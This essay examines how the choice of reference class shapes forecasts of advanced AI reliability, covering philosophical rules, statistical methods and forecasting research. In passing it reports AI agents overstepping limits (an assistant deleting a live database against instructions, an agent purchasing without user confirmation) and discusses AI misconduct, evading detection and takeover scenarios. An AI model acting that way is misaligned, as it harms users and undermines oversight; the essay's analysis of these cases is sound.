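# Reference class choice in arguments about the reliability of advanced AI

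## What a reference class argument is

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. An insurer uses one when it bases a young driver's premium on the accidents of other young drivers, as does a doctor who quotes a survival rate. The frequency of the outcome in the class is called the base rate.

People use reference class arguments to predict how reliable advanced AI will be, largely because the systems they care about are new or do not exist yet. One person expects AI to fail as simple automation did, breaking down as soon as conditions changed. Another points to the software behind banks and airliners, which is enormously complicated and mostly works. Someone else compares AI with human institutions, which have long gotten work done with fallible and sometimes dishonest people. These comparisons give very different answers, and it is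 often hard to tell whether two people disagree about AI itself or only about what to compare it with.

### The form of the argument

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A share p of the members of class R failed.
- This system is a member of R.
- So the probability that this system fails is about p.

Logicians call the step to the last line direct inference, or a statistical syllogism. It is not deductive, since the system can run for decades without trouble even if both premises are true. The support they give rests on an unstated assumption that nothing else we know about the system distinguishes it from the rest of R in a way relevant to failure. Suppose that 10 of 100 hospital record systems failed in their first year. A hospital about to install another one can start from an estimate of 10%. If it then learns that its vendor's last three systems all failed,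 10% is a poor estimate, even though both premises are still true.

A critic can argue that the count is wrong, that the system does not belong to R, or that it belongs to R but R is the wrong class to judge it by. Membership is rarely hard to establish for AI, which is software, automation, a commercial product, and much else. The hard part is choosing among those classes, and the form of the argument does not help with that choice.

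### One case belongs to many classes

In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty of choosing a reference class with a man he called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith belongs to all of these classes and to indefinitely many more, since every attribute he has puts him in another one, and nothing marks one of them as the right class for estimating his chance of living another year.

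Choosing between two reference classes is easier when one sits inside the other. The narrower class shares more features with Smith but has fewer members to count, and philosophers have proposed formal rules for balancing the two considerations. In Venn's harder example, the classes only overlap. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for living in Madeira, that nine out of ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) are better off for it, and that John Smith is now a consumptive Englishman. The two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

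Both statistics can be true, but they settle much less than they seem to. If consumptives make up no more than a tenth of the English in Madeira, and the English no more than a tenth of the consumptives, then the consumptive English could all thrive there, or all die there, without contradicting either figure. Venn was inclined to use the figure for consumptives, because a man's lungs probably matter more to his health than his birthplace. But he pointed out that this is medical knowledge, which neither table contains. The proper solution is to count consumptive Englishmen separately.

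He added that an insurance office could charge Smith by either table and break even in the long run, but only until consumptive Englishmen noticed that one table was cheaper and all chose it.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that run on them, belongs to several reference classes at once. It is software, but programmers did not write out its rules as they would for a payroll system. When written code goes wrong, someone can usually find the line responsible and change it. A trained model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers run it on many examples, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly whenever the output is off. The result can work remarkably well, but there is no line to look up, and even the developers often cannot explain a particular failure or show that it will not happen again.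 An AI agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. It can search the web, edit files or issue a refund, look at the result and choose its next step, and it may do much of this before any person checks. The records of ordinary software and of automation each cover part of what such an agent is, and the record of people who act on others' behalf perhaps covers some of the rest.

### What counts as a failure

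The word "failed" in the first premise needs to be defined as carefully as the class. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what it should, without failure, over a stated amount of use in stated conditions. The amount of use is called the exposure and might be measured in hours, miles or tasks. By this definition, nobody can check the claim "AI is unreliable" until the speaker specifies what counts as a failure, how much use they have in mind, and under what conditions.

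Exposure alone can turn the answer round. If each task fails with probability q, and the failures are independent, then reliability over n tasks is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand, that comes to 99% over ten tasks and 37% over a thousand. Someone who uses the system now and then will find it excellent, while a company that runs it ten thousand times a day can count on failures daily. (Independence is itself a strong assumption for copies of one model, which may all go wrong for the same reason. Engineers call that a common-cause failure.)

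*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual practice in AI with that in aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. AI agents are usually scored by the share of test tasks they get right, often on a single run. Comparing the two figures would also require knowing how many tasks the agent does per hour and what share of its errors are catastrophic.

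An average success rate also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each get 60% of tasks right. One always succeeds at the same 60% and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at any task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts at a task. With enough attempts, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail at any of them. Success can also depend on conditions as minor as the wording of a request. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent books the right flight when a customer asks for Friday morning but the wrong one when a colleague writes "Friday AM".

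A reference class argument also needs to specify the kind of failure, because disputants conflate outcomes that need different evidence. Routine errors, such as a wrong date or an invented citation, are frequent and therefore easy to count. Rare severe accidents are harder to measure. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, both with 80% accuracy, one of which occasionally misnames a folder while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. The accuracy figure doesn't capture this difference. A short clean record doesn't help much either, because a thousand tasks without a disaster hardly distinguish a system that has one every ten thousand tasks from a system that has one every million.

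The remaining outcome is that the system competently pursues something harmful that its users do not want. Nothing malfunctions in the ordinary sense. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure this outcome, but they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated (its stated confidence matches how often it is right) and still pursue goals at odds with the user's intent.

Poor reliability makes routine errors more likely, and probably severe accidents too. But it may well make competent misconduct less dangerous, because an unreliable system will have trouble carrying out a long scheme. If a system gets each step right 80% of the time and has no chance to notice mistakes and try again, a twenty-step plan succeeds about 1% of the time. So "AI will be unreliable, like the automation before it" could be a warning or a reassurance, depending on which outcome the speaker has in mind.

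Real incidents are not always easy to classify. Three that Rabanser and colleagues mention are a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The chatbot's advice looks like a routine error. The deletion was a severe accident, but it could also count as misconduct because the instructions had forbidden it. The purchase is harder still to classify, because the agent completed the transaction correctly but skipped the approval. Two people who classify these cases differently will get different base rates from the same list of incidents.

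### Classes, analogies and the outside view

A reference class needs enough members, and similar enough members, to give a frequency. A comparison with only one or a few cases, or with cases too unlike the new one, is an analogy. As a rough test, a comparison is an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the supposed class more than they differ from one another. A builder who finished thirty of forty similar houses late can give a fairly definite estimate of how likely the forty-first is to be late. Someone who picks five inventions that disappointed their backers and adds AI as the sixth is making an analogy, even though "five out of five" sounds like a statistic.

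Analogies help us notice ways a thing might go wrong, and sometimes nothing better is available. But they cannot give us the value of p in the first premise, and a percentage based on an analogy is a guess.

Forecasters distinguish the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases, from the inside view, a forecast from the details and causes of the case at hand. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that the resulting forecasts, based on plans and scenarios, are too optimistic. A company about to let an agent handle refunds takes the inside view when it examines the model, test results and safeguards and asks what could go wrong. It takes the outside view when it asks how many comparable launches ended badly. Although the original sense of "outside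 view" requires a class with a record, people discussing AI now also use the term for trend lines, deference to experts and gut feeling, and they disagree about whether to keep it.

The two views overlap, though, because deciding which launches are comparable takes some idea of what makes launches fail, much as Venn needed to know something about lungs to choose a reference class.

### Four classes for one technology

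The candidate reference classes for AI can differ widely. In a short essay, *Four lenses on AI risks* (2023), Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, looks at AI in four ways, "each putting AI in a different reference class", and each class has its own way of failing.

The first treats AI as software. Crawford argues that all software has bugs, and that it has more of them the more complex it is and the less its makers understand it. Developers can only train an AI model, not design it, so they understand it very poorly and it is certain to have bugs. Testing will catch some of them, and others will appear only in use. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how reliable AI will be. Airliner flight software also has bugs, and people still fly. Because all software has bugs, their presence doesn't distinguish reliable software from unreliable software. That requires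 failure rates per hour or per task, and some measure of how bad the failures were.

One possible reference class for AI is complex systems such as the financial system, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning. Someone who accepts this class will worry less about routine errors and more about rare severe accidents. Because a quiet decade is what one would see before such a collapse, they will also give much less weight to the months an AI system has run without incident than someone who thinks of it as ordinary software.

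The third comparison is with an agent whose interests differ from those of the person it acts for. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Crawford's examples are a demagogue who claims to represent the people while seeking power and an employee who chases a bonus at the company's expense. Training such agents to follow rules will teach some of them the rules and others how to avoid getting caught. The failure here is competent misconduct, and the remedies Crawford has in mind are the ones societies use on people, such as law, reputation and limits on power. He argues that, at a minimum, an AI should get no more freedom and no less scrutiny than a human would. In March 2023 he wrote that the leading AIs were not autonomous agents, though he expected such agents to arrive. They now have, so this class fits better than it did then.

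The last comparison is between AI and a more advanced culture or species, such as the Western empires that overran other societies or the early humans who spread over the Earth. Crawford treats this as the most extreme form of the principal–agent problem, with an agent far more powerful than its principal. If AI resembles the advanced culture, at best people assimilate into it and share its benefits, and at worst it enslaves them or wipes them out. If it resembles the new species, people at best live like well-kept pets and at worst go extinct, possibly through mere neglect. He calls this a reference class, like the others, but by the test above it is an analogy. Humans came to dominate the planet only once. There have been more empires, but they were all made up of humans, and an AI differs from any of them far more than they differed from one another. Crawford suggests that how much a person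 worries about extinction probably depends on whether such scenarios strike that person as far-fetched or as obviously how things will go, and there is no count of past cases to correct either impression.

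## Rules for choosing a class when several fit

Venn left the choice of class to people with medical knowledge. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have since tried to replace that judgement with rules, which can be compared using an invented example. A company is about to install an AI agent that can issue refunds without approval. Of 1,000 business software systems with a known history, 10 failed badly in their first year. Of the 1,000, 40 could move money on their own, and 2 of those 40 failed badly. The base rate of bad failure is 1% in the broad class and 5% in the narrow one, and the agent belongs to both.

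### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

In 1949 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. Without the reliability requirement, one could keep adding features until the class contained only the new case, which has no record yet. But the rule sets no threshold for reliability. If a class has 2 failures in 40 cases, a 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it covers the true rate in at least 95% of samples) runs from under 1% to about 17%. The rule allows one forecaster to accept that interval and use 5%, and another to find it too wide and return to the broader class's 1%.

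Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, would narrow a class only by relevant features, meaning those that affect the outcome on average. One of his examples is a New York drug case in which the court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven trips when he wasn't caught. The estimate came from the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers at Kennedy airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but there was no reason to think that this affected how much he carried. Narrowing a class by an irrelevant feature discards cases without changing the expected rate. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so keeping a quarter of the cases doubles the error.

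There is a good argument for choosing the narrower class when the features that define it are relevant. Suppose a forecaster gives every member of a class the same probability v of failing, and a fraction f of them fail. The average squared error of the forecasts is f(1 − v)² + (1 − f)v², which equals f(1 − f) + (v − f)², and this is smallest when v = f. Thorn proves in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that v = f is also best under every proper scoring rule, meaning any measure of accuracy on which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The result holds within each subclass, so a forecaster who knows the subclass rates and uses them will do at least as well overall as one who uses the rate for the whole class.

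Thorn acknowledges that this assumes a lot. The proof compares only forecasters who treat cases alike when they cannot tell them apart. It also depends on how forecasts are scored. Under absolute error, the best forecast is zero for any class in which fewer than half the members fail. The proof concerns total accuracy over all members of the class, so it guarantees nothing about any one of them. It also requires the forecaster to know the true rate in the narrow class, whereas 2 in 40 comes from a small sample.

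### Homogeneous classes

Wesley Salmon, in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, explains when the narrowing can stop. He calls a class A homogeneous for an outcome B if no further division of A changes the probability of B, so that P(B | A and C) = P(B | A) for every property C that could divide A. "Objectively" means that no division that changes the probability exists, not just that nobody has found one. The 1,000 systems are probably not homogeneous, since the power to move money seems to matter. If nothing else about the 40 matters, their true failure rate is the right probability for the agent, and further narrowing is pointless.

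Nobody can check whether a class is homogeneous. As *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out, the definition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and no finite amount of data can rule them all out. There may also be no nontrivial homogeneous classes to find. *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* (Salmon, 1974) discusses Coffa's objection that the only homogeneous classes are those in which the outcome happens to every member or to none.

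Coffa's objection is a problem especially for software. A program with no randomness always gives the same result for the same input and state. A detailed enough description will therefore divide its runs into groups that always fail and groups that never do, and a failure rate of 1% reflects only how often the bad inputs turn up. Salmon's definition is still useful to a critic, who can show that a class is too broad by finding a division that clearly changes the rate.

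### When the narrow evidence is vague

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng (2001) proposed rules for evidence that comes as a range. Suppose the rate in the narrow class is between 20% and 60%, and the rate in the broad class is exactly 20%. The broad figure falls within the narrow range, so the two do not conflict, and Kyburg and Teng would use the more precise one, 20%. If the broad rate were 19%, it would fall outside the range, so the narrow class would take precedence and the answer would be 20% to 60%.

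The philosopher Christian Wallmann objects that a change of one percentage point should not turn a definite forecast into a vague one, and that these rules treat every value in a range alike, although a sample usually makes the middle more likely than the ends. In an example he takes from an earlier critic, a company fills urns with balls, 51% of them red, but the share in its Taiwan division is somewhere between 1% and 52%. Someone who follows Kyburg and Teng would use the 51% for an urn from Taiwan and bet on red, even though red balls are the minority at almost every value in the range.

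Thorn avoids the conflict by estimating the narrow rate from the broad one. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers. Bill belongs to the company's command unit of ten, in which the share of such officers is either 20% or 30%. Of all the possible groups of ten soldiers from the company, slightly more include two of these officers than include three. The expected share is therefore just under 25%, and Thorn takes that as the probability that Bill is a non-commissioned officer.

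This method looks sensible only when the possible rates are close together. Wallmann calculates that if the share in the command unit were either 20% or 70%, the method would make 20% about 156 times as likely as 70%, because few random groups of ten differ that much from the company they come from. Raising the higher possible share can even lower the estimate, from about 27% when the possibilities are 20% and 40% to about 22% when they are 20% and 60%.

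Wallmann attributes the problem to the use of random groups. Most random subsets resemble the whole, but people choose a reference class because they expect its defining feature to make a difference, and they are often right. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, vary a great deal with age, sex and education. He would therefore start with how much rates vary among the subclasses people actually use, then update on whatever data the narrow class provides. He suggests ways to measure that variation but does not measure it himself.

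### Classes that only overlap

When neither class contains the other, as with Venn's consumptive Englishman, Reichenbach held that we can draw no conclusion until we have data on the overlap. Kyburg and Teng would give a range that covers both rates, so the chance that Madeira helps the man would be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Franklin discusses a Texan philosopher in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and calls the problem unsolved. But Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that we can often reach a reasonable and informative conclusion by using a class narrower than either.

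Even a wide range of estimates from different reference classes can miss the correct answer. To illustrate how hard it is to choose a class, Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending had paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians, and Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if the class is everyone attending, 10% if it is scouts and 33% if it is Canadians. But nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people, and only ten paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred, so the probability that he did not pay is zero, which is outside the range of the three rates. This can be worked out from the original counts but not from the percentages alone.

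An AI agent is in much the same position as the Englishman, because it can be classed with both payroll systems and employees. Reichenbach would advise collecting statistics on agents themselves.

### Other meanings of probability

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects not only the view that probabilities are frequencies but also the rival interpretations, except those that leave probability with too little content to guide anyone.

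- On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.
- On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which some evidence supports a hypothesis. That varies with the evidence one includes and the language one uses to describe it.
- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features define the set-up. For the refund agent it could be the model, the model with its tools, or the model with its tools in the week after Christmas.
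- Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If the only requirement is that a person's beliefs fit together, no class is needed, but then a person may believe that the agent has a 1% chance of failing, or a 90% chance, whatever the records contain. Once beliefs also have to match known frequencies, the believer must choose which frequencies.

Hájek thinks that treating every probability as conditional solves part of the puzzle. The agent's chance of failure is 1% given that it is business software and 5% given that it can also move money, and the two figures are consistent. But the company still has to choose which figure to act on, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* applies his argument to medicine, where a doctor who tells a patient that he has a 10% chance of a stroke has already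 chosen which patients to compare him with.

### Too few cases or too unlike

Statisticians see a trade-off between how many cases a class has and how similar they are. Luck has a large effect on a rate drawn from few cases, while a rate drawn from many unlike cases can be precise but wrong.

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that choosing a reference class involves the same trade-off as fitting a curve to data. A curve that is too simple misses the pattern, while one that is too complicated fits the random noise in the old points and so predicts new ones badly. A class with too many defining features has the same problem.

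Cheng suggests that courts score the reference classes proposed by each side with a model selection criterion, a formula that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. For example, a woman who blames a chemical spill for her cancer will want to compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of the disease, because that makes her risk before the spill look low. The company will point out that she smokes. Lawyers won't propose a silly class, such as women who like sushi and drive red cars, because jurors would reject it. Nobody knows how to use this method to find the best of all possible classes, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better.

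In the refund example, the question is whether the 40 systems should have their own rate. Giving them 5% and the other 960 systems 0.8% fits the record better than giving all of them 1%. Statisticians measure the improvement as twice the gain in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed results under the assumed rates), which here is 3.6. The Akaike Information Criterion, which Cheng recommends, allows an extra rate if the improvement is more than 2, so it favours the smaller class and its 5% rate. The Bayesian Information Criterion, which is equally standard, requires the improvement to exceed the natural logarithm of the number of cases. For 1,000 cases that is 6.9, so this criterion favours the full class and its 1% rate.

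Franklin accepts that Cheng's approach is workable but doubts that its theory is well grounded, and he thinks the statistical literature has equally credible alternatives. According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, these criteria cannot prevent overfitting when people design the candidates after seeing the data, or consider too many candidates without a good reason for each. This creates a risk of abuse in arguments about AI, because people who propose a class usually know beforehand what rate it will give.

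Model selection criteria face a more basic obstacle when applied to AI, because they compare different ways of describing one body of data. The records of complex software and human institutions are separate bodies of data, with different kinds of failure and different measures of exposure. The criteria can help decide how finely to divide the software record, but they cannot determine whether software or institutions are the better reference class.

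### Using both classes

Instead of choosing between a narrow class and a broad one, a forecaster can take a weighted average:

(failures in the narrow class + k × broad rate) / (cases in the narrow class + k)

Here k is the number of cases that the broad class counts for. In the refund example, k = 100 gives (2 + 1) / 140, or 2.1%, and k = 20 gives (2 + 0.2) / 60, or 3.7%. If k is zero the answer is the narrow rate of 5%, and as k grows it approaches the broad rate of 1%. (Strictly, the broad rate should leave out the 40 systems already counted, but that makes little difference here.)

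People can argue sensibly about the value of k because it depends on how much failure rates vary between subclasses, the variation that Wallmann wanted to start from. Under the usual mathematical assumption that subclass rates follow a beta distribution, k = 100 means that they typically differ from the broad rate by about 1 percentage point, and k = 20 means about 2.2 points. Someone with records for many subclasses can estimate k from them. Without such records, k is a judgement, but it matters less as data come in. With 20 failures in 400 narrow cases, k = 100 gives an estimate of 4.2% and k = 20 gives 4.8%.

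A low k gives more weight to the narrow record, whether that record is good or bad, so it is not pessimistic in itself. If none of the 40 systems had failed, k = 100 would give 0.7% and k = 20 only 0.3%.

The formula still needs a broad class, and that choice can matter more than k. If the company used a broad class with a 10% failure rate, perhaps all large technology projects, the estimate with k = 100 would be 8.6% instead of 2.1%. The original dispute can therefore recur as a dispute about the broad rate, and pooling several unlike classes is harder still.

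### One forecast or many

Roth and Tolbert's main result is that the choice of class causes less trouble for people who make many forecasts. Suppose the refund agent is running and handles thousands of requests. The company has two statistical models that estimate the probability of an error on each request, one from the size of the refund and the other from the customer's history. In every class of requests examined so far, each model's average forecast may match the share that went wrong. The two models can still disagree about many individual requests.

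But the requests on which the two models disagree form a new class to check. These are the requests where their forecasts differ by more than some tolerance ε, and they can be split into those where the first model's forecast is higher and those where it is lower. In the larger of these two groups, the models' average forecasts are more than ε apart, so the actual error rate cannot be within ε/2 of both. If the first model's average forecast there is 20%, the second's is 5%, and errors occur on 8% of the requests, then the first model's average forecast is much too high, and lowering its forecasts for that group makes it more accurate.

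The company can then look for disagreements again. Each correction reduces the squared error of at least one model by some minimum amount, and squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. When it does, the models agree to within ε on all but a fraction ε of the requests, and neither is less accurate than at the start. The amount of data needed does not depend on how much information the models use about each case. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough for agreement to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, if the models were reasonably accurate to begin with.

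This does not settle any single forecast. Even if every model gives 7% for a certain request, a finer division of the data could give a different figure. Whether advanced AI as a technology will turn out to be reliable is also a single forecast, and there is no set of 34,000 similar technologies to check it against.

Asking about tasks instead of the technology can provide many cases, and the result then applies to an agent already at work, provided that the tasks the company checks come from the same distribution as the ones it wants to forecast. A new model, or an old model in a new job, may not meet that condition. Rare disasters are also a problem. At a tolerance of 5 percentage points, two models would count as agreeing even if one put the chance of a disaster at zero and the other at 4%. By the same formula, a tolerance of one in a thousand would require about 30 billion cases.

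### When a class is only an analogy

All of these methods assume that the new case belongs with the old ones. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the rough test for an analogy, whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another, in an online discussion about the term "outside view". He reasoned that in the experiments where people did well with the outside view, they were predicting another case of the same kind, as when someone uses past years to predict how late they will be with this year's Christmas presents. Success at that is little evidence that the outside view works for cases of a different kind.

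By this test, the next version of the refund agent can reasonably be classed with earlier versions. It is less clear whether the first such agent belongs with the 40 older payment systems. Those systems differ in size, age and purpose, but programmers wrote out the rules for all of them and not for the agent. Whether this difference is bigger than the others depends on how much each feature affects failure, which the test does not measure.

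Another participant in the discussion replied that the distinction is a matter of degree, because this Christmas is not a random draw from past Christmases either. Someone has to judge that it is similar enough, and decide whether to count the last ten years, every year since they grew up, or their whole life. This is the same kind of judgement as finding a class for AI, though far easier.

The reply seems right, and the weighting formula can express degrees of likeness by giving a less similar class a smaller k. But k affects the estimate only once there are some narrow cases. With none, the formula reduces to k × broad rate / k, which equals the broad rate for any k. Suppose two people use the older payment systems as the broad class for the first refund agents. One thinks those systems are an excellent guide and sets k at 100, while the other thinks they are hardly relevant and sets it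 at 5. Both start with an estimate of 5%. If 2 of the first 10 agents then fail, the first person's estimate rises to 6.4% and the second's to 15%.

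## What forecasting research shows about comparison classes

Psychologists have studied reference classes mostly as a remedy for overconfident forecasts. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described a five-step procedure for correcting an expert's estimate with the record of similar cases. They published the procedure in a journal in 1979, and most later work on the subject builds on it.

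### The five-step correction

Their main example is a publisher who wants to know how many copies a new book will sell.

1. Choose a reference class with a known spread of outcomes, or one that the expert can estimate with some confidence. Here it is books of the same kind.
2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how much outcomes vary. Books of this kind sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The expert likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
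4. Estimate how well such details predict outcomes. The measure is the correlation ρ between predictions and results, which is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. An expert without records can instead guess how often they would pick the better seller out of two manuscripts. If that share is s, then 2s − 1 is a rough substitute for ρ, so 80% gives 0.6.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

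In effect, the forecast gives the expert's impression a weight of ρ and the class average a weight of 1 − ρ. If the publisher switches to a class that sells 1,000 more copies on average, the forecast rises by 400 copies when ρ is 0.6 and by 900 when ρ is 0.1. The less a forecaster can tell from the details of a case, the more the choice of class matters, and people arguing about AI systems that do not exist yet have few details to go on.

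One objection is that a procedure like this will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that, but replied that a fallible expert can identify a few exceptional cases only by also mistaking many ordinary ones for exceptional. This is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of books, but less satisfying for someone who must forecast a single technology and cares mostly about exceptional outcomes.

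Kahneman and Tversky meant the procedure to counter the planning fallacy, their term for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when they remember earlier overruns. Planners consider specific problems, find each one unlikely, and conclude that the plan is safe. But if ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of delaying a building, the chance of at least one delay is 65%. Wishful thinking is part of the explanation, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often make the mistake even when they are penalized for it.

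Kahneman described his experience of the planning fallacy in a 2023 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist. About fifty years earlier, he and some colleagues were writing a school textbook, and he asked each of them to write down how long it would take to finish. All the answers were between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known this but hadn't used it in his own estimate, and Kahneman admits that he ignored it too after hearing it.

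### Little advice on which class to use

The textbook group had an obvious class to use, but Kahneman and Tversky knew that most forecasters have several to choose from. For a book, they considered other books by the same author, books on the same topic, and hardcover novels in general. They saw the usual trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise, but gave no general way of deciding. Theising (2024) points out in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* that their only rule was to use similar cases.

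They did have a useful suggestion for cases that seem too different to compare, which is to change the quantity being compared. The cost of developing a new drug is little help in estimating the cost of developing a new aircraft. But the percentage by which each project exceeded its budget may be comparable, because it reflects how realistic planners are. A similar approach might work for AI. A chatbot and a payroll system do very different jobs, but one could still compare how much worse each performed in use than in testing.

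In the 2023 interview, Kahneman recommended looking at several reference classes. In his view, if they lead to roughly the same forecast, it is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. The classes people propose for AI lead to widely different forecasts, so by his advice, forecasters who use them need to think more.

Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Researchers have since studied whether using a reference class helps and whether the choice of class matters. They have better evidence on the first question.

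### Whether using a class helps

The best-known evidence comes from four forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test or a no-fly zone over Syria. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that one team, the Good Judgment Project, ran within the tournaments. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of less than an hour and others to no training.

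The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening, and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)², or 0.18. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

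| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are modest but impressive for an hour of training, and because people were randomly assigned, the training probably caused them. Reference classes may not be the reason, because the course covered much else, including how to average forecasts, when to update them and which biases to watch for. In the first year the team also tried a course on scenarios, which taught people to question their assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases. This is closer to the inside view, and the course's listed principles did not include comparison classes. The people who took it improved by 11%, about as much as those whose course included comparison classes.

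Chang and colleagues have more specific evidence from the fourth year, when the course taught ten principles. Trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Using comparison classes was the only one associated with significantly better accuracy. Explanations with that box ticked averaged a score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for trained forecasters who ticked no box. But forecasters ticked it for only 580 of about 6,700 explanations.

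The same data show why it is risky to infer cause from these figures. Forecasters who ticked the box for a post-mortem, meaning a review of what went right or wrong, had by far the worst scores. Chang and colleagues think this is because people usually conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone badly. The figure for comparison classes could mislead in a similar way if good forecasters tend to like using them, or if people mention comparison classes mainly when a good one is easy to find.

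People are also poor judges of how they reached a conclusion, so *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, looks at forecasters' written rationales. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last launch of that kind had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues took 200 rationales, half with a comparison class and half without, and trained a program to tell them apart by their vocabulary. Words like "year", "last" and "average" suggested a comparison class. The program then gave every other rationale a score between 0 and 1.

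In a 2019 tournament, the correlation between a forecaster's average score and their accuracy was 0.18 across 485 forecasters. In the earlier Good Judgment data, it was 0.32 across 1,948 forecaster-years (one person taking part in one year), higher than for any other measured feature of the writing. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy.

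For the fourth year, Karvetski and colleagues could compare the program's scores with the ticked boxes. The two had a correlation of only 0.29, so at least one of them is a poor measure of whether people used a comparison class. The program's scores predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.33 against 0.15 for the boxes. But they had a correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings of comparison class use.

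All of these are correlations, because nobody randomly told some forecasters to use comparison classes and others not to. There are several other ways they could have come about:

- **Effort.** Better forecasters wrote more, and in the 2019 data longer rationales scored much higher for comparison classes. Length doesn't explain everything, since comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did.
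- **Teams and training.** The figure of 0.32 pools people who worked alone with people who worked in teams, and untrained people with trained ones. Teams and training both improved accuracy, and both went with higher comparison-class scores.
- **Talent.** The pool also includes "superforecasters", whom the organisers had picked for their earlier results. They too scored higher for comparison classes, but they may have been better at many other things.

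Training also seems to have changed people's use of comparison classes very little. Among rationales of equal length, those by trained people scored about 0.02 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. A program that often misreads rationales would understate the change, but it is hard to attribute most of the improvement in accuracy to such a small change. So reference classes probably help with this kind of question, but nobody has measured how much.

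### Whether it matters which class

Construction planners have the most practical experience with reference classes. They look up how far similar projects went over budget and raise their own cost estimate by a percentage called an uplift. Based on one set of past data, a rail project needs an uplift of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% for a 90% chance. Britain requires this kind of forecast for government-sponsored transport projects.

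The uplift can depend heavily on the choice of class. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, cites average cost overruns of 40% for rail, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. A new railway signalling system could reasonably be classed as rail or as information technology, and the two classes would lead to very different budgets.

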